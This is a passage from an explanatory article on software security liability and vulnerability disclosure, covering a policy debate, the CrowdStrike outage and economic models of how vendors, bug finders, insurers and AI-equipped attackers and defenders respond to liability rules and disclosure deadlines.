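Jamil Jaffer, who runs a national security institute at George Mason University's law school and invests in security companies, opposed liability in the debate with Rosenzweig. He argued that it would crush innovation and entrench large firms, which can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. He also said vendors already release security updates several times a week, so it wasn't clear what problem the law would solve.

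Rosenzweig answered that insecurity harms people who have no say in how much a company spends on preventing it. When the fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut down after a 2021 cyberattack, parts of the US East Coast ran short of petrol, and the company didn't pay for its customers' four days without fuel. Rosenzweig also pointed out that the ten flaws attackers used most often, according to a US government list, were all several years old. An old flaw usually has a fix that somebody failed to install, so this is better evidence against operators than vendors. A liability rule aimed at vendors would leave much of that problem unsolved.

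The evidence on whether liability slows innovation is thin on both sides. Jaffer said liability had held companies back in Europe, but the EU had not yet adopted its software liability rules in 2023. He also compared the fast progress of software with the slow progress of cars, but the two differ in many ways besides liability. Rosenzweig replied that carmakers kept innovating under liability and that Tesla developed self-driving cars despite it, which shows only that liability doesn't stop innovation altogether. Start-ups are a real concern, because a single large claim could put one out of business. Legislators could exempt small firms or cap their damages, although a small firm may write the portal for hundreds of hospitals.

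CrowdStrike seems to have faced only a mild threat of losing customers, which casts some doubt on the claim that customers already punish vendors enough. Its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier, and Delta was still using Falcon when the judge ruled in 2025. Switching security software is expensive, and customers may reasonably believe that a company will be more careful after a terrible mistake.

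Almost everyone agrees that volunteers should not pay for flaws in code they give away. The Biden strategy, the EU's Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act all protect them and place responsibility on the company that sells a product containing the code. A company that profits from open source can pay for an AI scan and send patches with its reports. But it might also send maintainers hundreds of reports and demand quick repairs, which would shift work onto the volunteers.

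Vendors might also pass the cost to insurers, as CrowdStrike did with its settlements, and bear little of it themselves. Insurers can restore some of the incentive to prevent flaws by charging more to vendors that don't search their code or accept reports. An insurer could require monthly AI scans at the next policy renewal, sooner than a legislature could. The bigger difficulty is that one software failure can hit many customers at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict next year's total, but a single CrowdStrike update crashed eight million computers in a morning. Insurers may refuse to cover losses on that scale. Congress could cap what a vendor owes for a single event, as it has for nuclear power plants, but customers or taxpayers would then bear the rest.

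## Economic models of disclosure and liability

How a vendor responds to liability or a disclosure deadline depends largely on what it would lose by leaving a flaw unfixed. Economists study this with models, simplified accounts in which each person does what benefits them most. These models are useful for working out which facts matter and how a sensible rule could backfire. They are poor at predicting the size of an effect unless someone has measured the quantities in them, and few people have done that for software security.

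### When a vendor repairs a flaw

Suppose a vendor knows about one flaw and cares only about money. Let L be what customers would lose if attackers used the flaw, p the chance that they will, and C the cost of repair. Let s be the vendor's share of the loss, counting damages, refunds and cancelled contracts. Leaving the flaw alone costs the vendor s × p × L on average, so it makes the repair when

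s × p × L > C

Suppose p is 0.1, L is $20 million and C is $150,000. Customers face an average loss of $2 million, so the repair is worth making. The vendor will make it only if it bears more than 7.5% of that loss, because 7.5% of $2 million is $150,000. A vendor with a 4% share, slightly more than the share CrowdStrike bore of its largest customers' estimated losses in 2024, would expect to lose $80,000 and would leave the flaw in place.

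Liability raises s, the vendor's share of the loss. Schneier's *Information Security and Externalities* argues that if customers could sue, manufacturers would pay the full cost of poor software instead of part of it. Elsewhere, Schneier argues that the vendor shouldn't bear the whole loss, because the attacker and the network's owner are also responsible. A partial share often seems to be enough to make the vendor repair a flaw. In this example 10% would be enough, but if p were only 0.01, the vendor would need a 75% share. A modest share therefore leads vendors to fix the most dangerous flaws and leave many of the others.

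### Cheaper attacks and cheaper repairs

AI can change both p and C. The table shows the smallest share at which the vendor would repair the same $20 million flaw, again with hypothetical figures.

| Case | Chance of exploitation (p) | Cost of repair (C) | Smallest share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | $150,000 | 7.5% |
| AI helps attackers | 0.4 | $150,000 | 1.9% |
| AI helps with repairs | 0.1 | $15,000 | 0.75% |
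| AI helps both | 0.4 | $15,000 | 0.19% |

The vendor with a 4% share would now repair the flaw in every case but the first, without any change in the law. Customers are not necessarily safer, because if attackers are four times as likely to use a flaw, each unrepaired flaw costs customers $8 million on average instead of $2 million.

Repairs may not become ten times cheaper either. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), AI reduces the cost of reproducing a flaw, drafting a fix and writing a report that maintainers can act on. But Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that writing the patch is seldom the expensive part. Developers also have to work out what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions, schedule a release and get customers to upgrade.

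Sistany supports this with figures on known flaws that attackers were already using. Organisations fully repaired 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Security teams closed the flaws they reached about as quickly as before, but their workload had grown by 78%. As Sistany acknowledges, these figures describe operators who install patches, not vendors who write them, and no published breakdown of repair costs settles the question.

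Sistany also expects the remaining flaws to be worse than average. Teams tend to make the cheap repairs first, so what remains includes mistakes in a product's basic design, which are costly to change and often valuable to attackers. But a memory error in code that reads data from untrusted sources can be cheap to fix and very valuable to an attacker.

### Repairs that have to wait

The vendor's calculation treats each flaw separately, as if engineers were always free. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation's flaws as a queue, which stays manageable only while valid findings arrive more slowly than engineers can repair them. For example, a team that receives 10 valid findings a month and can repair 25 has no backlog. If AI triples the findings to 30, a backlog grows by five a month, even if every repair is worth making on its own.

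If a vendor bears the same share of every loss, raising that share makes it worth hiring more engineers but doesn't change which flaws the vendor should repair first, because the cost of each flaw rises in proportion. A liability rule might therefore do little for a year or two and more later, once vendors have had time to recruit.

Faghani assumes that developers keep introducing new flaws. Faster discovery then causes a surge in findings while people find the old flaws, after which findings settle at about the rate at which new ones appear. If this is right, some of the present backlogs are temporary, though the surge could last for years in old software.

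Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected systems. The paper's summary says that in networks with a few highly connected hubs, separating systems from each other can limit the spread more than faster repair does. In the detailed results for such a network, however, faster repair reduced risk more. With discovery at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.657, while weakening the connections by 60% lowered it only to 0.828. Doing both lowered it to 0.623. The inputs are assumptions, not measurements from real organisations, so the ranking might change in a real network.

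*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds the behaviour of attackers. In its model, the more attackers are already using an unpatched flaw, the faster it attracts others. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so being fast at one does not make up for being too slow at the other.

### When a finder reports a flaw

An outside finder makes a similar calculation. Let B be what the finder gains from a report, including any bounty, reputation and the satisfaction of having helped. Let q be the chance that the report leads to legal action and K what that would cost. The finder reports when

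B > q × K

Suppose the chance q that a report leads to legal action is one in a thousand, and the cost K of that action to the finder is $50,000, both hypothetical figures. The legal risk then costs the finder $50 per report on average, which most people who took the trouble to find a flaw would accept. But the risk of legal action, like the risk of receiving a threat, grows with the number of reports. If a finder uses an AI agent to find 1,000 flaws and reports them all, the chance of at least one legal action is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

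The larger number matters partly because many finders can't pay $50,000, even though the average cost per report is still $50 and the finder also collects 1,000 benefits. Someone who would lose their savings in a lawsuit might accept a risk of one in a thousand but not a risk of nearly two in three. A large AI developer with its own lawyers can treat the same lawsuit as a business expense, so the law discourages individuals much more than companies.

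AI also makes legal risk a larger share of the cost of finding a flaw, because it lowers the other costs. If a flaw takes $2,000 of skilled labour to find, a legal risk worth $50 adds 2.5% to the cost. If an agent finds it for $20, the same risk adds 250%. The benefit of each report probably falls too, since a researcher's thousandth report adds less to their reputation than the first.

Finders can reduce their legal risk by choosing their targets. Reporting flaws to open-source projects, or to companies that promise not to sue, is much less risky than reporting them to companies that have never invited reports. Legal risk may therefore affect where finders search more than how much they search, which would help explain why most flaws found by AI are in open-source code.

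Finders can also sell a flaw instead of reporting it. Reason's *The Economics of Software-Vulnerability Sales* argues that buyers who want to use a flaw often pay more than vendors, and that governments may offer sellers immunity. A finder who is willing to sell compares the payoff from reporting, B − q × K, with the sale price, so the legal risk of reporting makes selling more attractive. Most finders never consider selling, but a single sale can do more damage than many unreported flaws.

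### A cost that only honest finders pay

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) studies another cost to finders, the rules that bounty platforms have introduced against poor AI-written reports. These include deposits, limits on the number of reports and demands for a working demonstration. In the model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Researchers join only if their expected gain exceeds the cost of complying with the rules, which do not apply to attackers because they never use the platform.

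Rules that raise researchers' cost of taking part affect a vendor in two ways. Some researchers leave, so attackers find flaws first more often and losses from breaches rise. The vendor also receives fewer reports and spends less on triage. In the paper's main example, the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9, and those who stay search harder, but not enough to make up for those who leave. If triage costs nothing, the vendor's costs rise by about 9%. The rules save the vendor money only if triage is expensive enough, and that threshold is higher for vendors with more to lose from a breach.

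Legal risk resembles these rules, because a threat to sue researchers doesn't deter a criminal who already expects prison if caught. Unless it has more reports than it can handle, a hospital's software supplier therefore loses more by scaring away people who find flaws than a company whose breaches cost little.

The model has a serious gap if it is used to judge the platforms. Oyama and colleagues treat the growth in poor reports as background and leave it out of the equations, so every researcher the rules drive away in the model is an expert. A rule that mainly removed people submitting fabricated flaws would do less harm than the model predicts. The vendor in the example also keeps its bounty fixed when the rules change. A vendor that adjusts its bounty never gains from the rules at the values tested, because it can already discourage reports by paying less.

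### What a deadline does

The theory behind disclosure deadlines comes from *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008). In its model, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Because the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, it patches more slowly than would be best for society. A deadline makes it patch sooner, since attackers can use the details once the coordinator publishes them. The best policy in the model is to publish after a limited delay.

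The vendor's repair calculation shows why this can work. Liability raises s, while a threat to publish raises p. Suppose a vendor bears 2% of losses on the $20 million flaw. At p = 0.1 it expects to lose $40,000, so it won't spend $150,000 on a repair. If publication would raise p to 0.5, it expects to lose $200,000 and makes the repair. But if its share is 1%, publication raises its expected loss to $100,000. It still doesn't repair the flaw, and its customers' expected loss rises from $2 million to $10 million. With these figures, a deadline helps only if the vendor bears at least 1.5% of the loss, so liability and deadlines work better together.

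Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested the main prediction in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

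This is better evidence than theory alone, but the flaws that became public weren't a random sample. People may have published flaws that vendors were already close to fixing, which would exaggerate the effect of disclosure. The data also come from before vendors faced many deadlines at once. And faster patches may not have left customers better off, because attackers had the details too.

Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, model the risk that a public fix helps attackers reach customers who haven't installed it. A vendor whose customers update slowly may therefore have a reason beyond embarrassment to keep a flaw secret.

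*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, publishing a flaw reveals it to attackers who probably would not have found it. When searching is cheap, they would attack anyway, and disclosure benefits users who install the update. AI makes searching cheaper, so this result favours Anthropic's shorter deadlines if enough users install patches.

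In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws was a good idea at all. If a program contains thousands of them, repairing one leaves attackers with almost as many as before. Cheap AI searching could weaken this objection by finding a large share of a program's flaws, or strengthen it by producing reports faster than anyone repairs the flaws. The objection also depends heavily on how often different searchers find the same flaw, because repairing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have used it.

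### When both sides have the same AI

Few models include AI for both attackers and defenders. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theory paper, leaves a full treatment to future work. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides one by modelling the choices of an attacker, a defender and the AI developer that equips them.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker can also study the released patch to learn how to exploit the flaw. Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. Those probabilities imply the following average times for a single flaw, ignoring the attacker's option of studying the patch.

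| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, attacks became about a quarter more frequent when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but the defender's total losses barely changed. When the defender got the newer model first, those losses fell by about 28% and attacks returned to roughly their original frequency. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, and hardly at all from improvements that both sides receive. This supports early-access programs such as Project Glasswing.

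The probabilities are the weakest part of the analysis. Landolt and colleagues had an AI model play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from published test results. The attacker's lead in the second row is due as much to these estimates as to the defender's longer list of tasks. The simulated experts estimated that AI had improved exploit writing more than sixfold but patch testing only about threefold. If they underestimated progress in testing, the defender could keep the lead it had with GPT-4o.

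Landolt and colleagues varied the probabilities within the experts' range of disagreement, and early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. The best length of early access was much less stable. It was 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two, and it depended on an assumed cost to the developer of delaying release. The analysis also assumes that the attacker stays a generation behind until the developer releases the new AI model to everyone. That assumption fails if another company releases an equally good model or if someone steals the new one.

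The model also represents all defenders as one. In practice, a large software company may get early access while a small firm that writes hospital portals doesn't. The small firm then competes with attackers on equal terms, and other companies' faster patches don't help it.

### Paying for losses, patches or neither

The best-known comparison of liability rules, *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011), considers making the vendor pay for customers' losses from an attack, making it pay for their patching costs, and having the government set a minimum security standard. In the paper's model, some customers don't install patches because doing so costs money, and each unpatched customer increases the risk to the others.

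Making the vendor pay for losses works poorly. August's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that the vendor raises its price to reduce the number of users and so limit what it might owe. If the maker of a patient portal raises its fee to cover expected claims, some small clinics will give up the portal. Their patients will lose its benefits, even though the remaining hospitals are better protected. The simple repair calculation misses this effect because it treats the number of customers as fixed.

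If zero-day attacks are rare, a government standard can beat both kinds of liability, because vendors then have too little reason to invest in security. If zero-day attacks are common and patches are fairly cheap to install, the best policy is to make vendors pay part of the installation cost, for example by giving a discount to customers who install patches promptly. Neither result would help a hospital that has to cancel appointments to install an update, since that makes patching expensive.

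August's summary advises governments against liability for losses in general. But the published paper finds that this kind of liability can increase both investment and the overall benefit to society when vendors can invest in better security and zero-day attacks are rare enough.

Which result applies now depends on whether AI makes zero-day attacks more or less common. AI makes it easier for attackers to find unknown flaws, but also for vendors to find and remove them before release. If AI helps attackers more, sharing the cost of patches is the better policy in August and Tunca's model. If it helps vendors more, standards are the better policy, and liability for losses is also most likely to work.

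The result against liability depends on the vendor's power to raise prices. A vendor with strong competitors would have to absorb more of the cost or improve its software to reduce it. August and Tunca also didn't compare liability for negligence or liability limited to easy flaws, which most American proposals involve. A vendor could avoid either kind of liability by taking more care, without driving customers away. Their paper is therefore a stronger argument against making vendors pay for every loss than against liability in general.

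### Liability for flaws the vendor knows about

A similar calculation shows how strongly a rule limited to flaws the vendor knew about could discourage it from accepting reports. Let s₁ be the vendor's share of losses from flaws it knows about and s₀ its share from flaws it doesn't. Before a report arrives, the vendor expects to lose s₀ × p × L. Afterwards it either pays C for the repair or risks s₁ × p × L, whichever is cheaper. The report is therefore worth

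s₀ × p × L − (the smaller of C and s₁ × p × L)

to the vendor. Suppose the law sets s₁ at 50% and s₀ at zero, and take the first example's figures again. Before the report, the vendor expects to lose nothing. Afterwards it faces an expected loss of $1 million unless it spends $150,000 on a repair, so the report has cost it $150,000. If its engineers are too busy to make the repair in time, the report costs it the full $1 million. A vendor that thinks only of money would rather have no reporting address, and might send a lawyer's letter to anyone who looks for flaws.

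The rule still does some good, because any report that gets through now leads to a repair. But fewer reports may arrive, and legislators would see only the high repair rate among those that do.

The problem disappears if the vendor is equally liable for flaws it doesn't know about, as under the EU's rule for injuries. With both shares at 50%, the same report saves the vendor $850,000, because it can spend $150,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. The report is worth having even at a much smaller share for unknown flaws, as long as s₀ exceeds 7.5%, the same threshold at which the vendor would repair a flaw it already knew about.

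The effect is also smaller when the knowledge is public. In a post on the Dailydave mailing list (2020), the security researcher Dave Aitel describes a proposal in which the maker of a home router lists every piece of code inside it. If one has a known flaw and the maker doesn't release an update in a reasonable time, the maker pays for the resulting damage. A maker can't avoid knowing about a flaw in the CVE catalogue by refusing to accept reports, though it could still avoid learning about flaws in its own code.

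The vendor's own AI scans create the same kind of knowledge, and claimants can demand the scan records in court. Sistany adds that a thief who stole those records would have a list of confirmed ways to break in. A vendor that worries about either risk may scan less.

Measuring vendors by the share of known flaws they fix has the same drawback. A vendor that finds 100 flaws and fixes 60 scores 60%. If it had used a weaker tool, found only the 50 easiest and fixed them all, it would score 100%, though its product would be less secure. Sistany writes that any such measure "penalises looking" and suggests that vendors publish the scope and settings of their scans beside the score. Buyers could then see whether a better score came from more repairs or from a narrower search.

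Proving what a vendor knew is hard when the vendor holds all the evidence. Sistany argues that a duty based on a company's internal knowledge needs an independent record of that knowledge. An outsider's report can serve as that record, while a flaw found by the vendor's own AI agent may exist only in files the vendor controls. In practice, a rule for known flaws would apply most reliably to flaws that outsiders reported.
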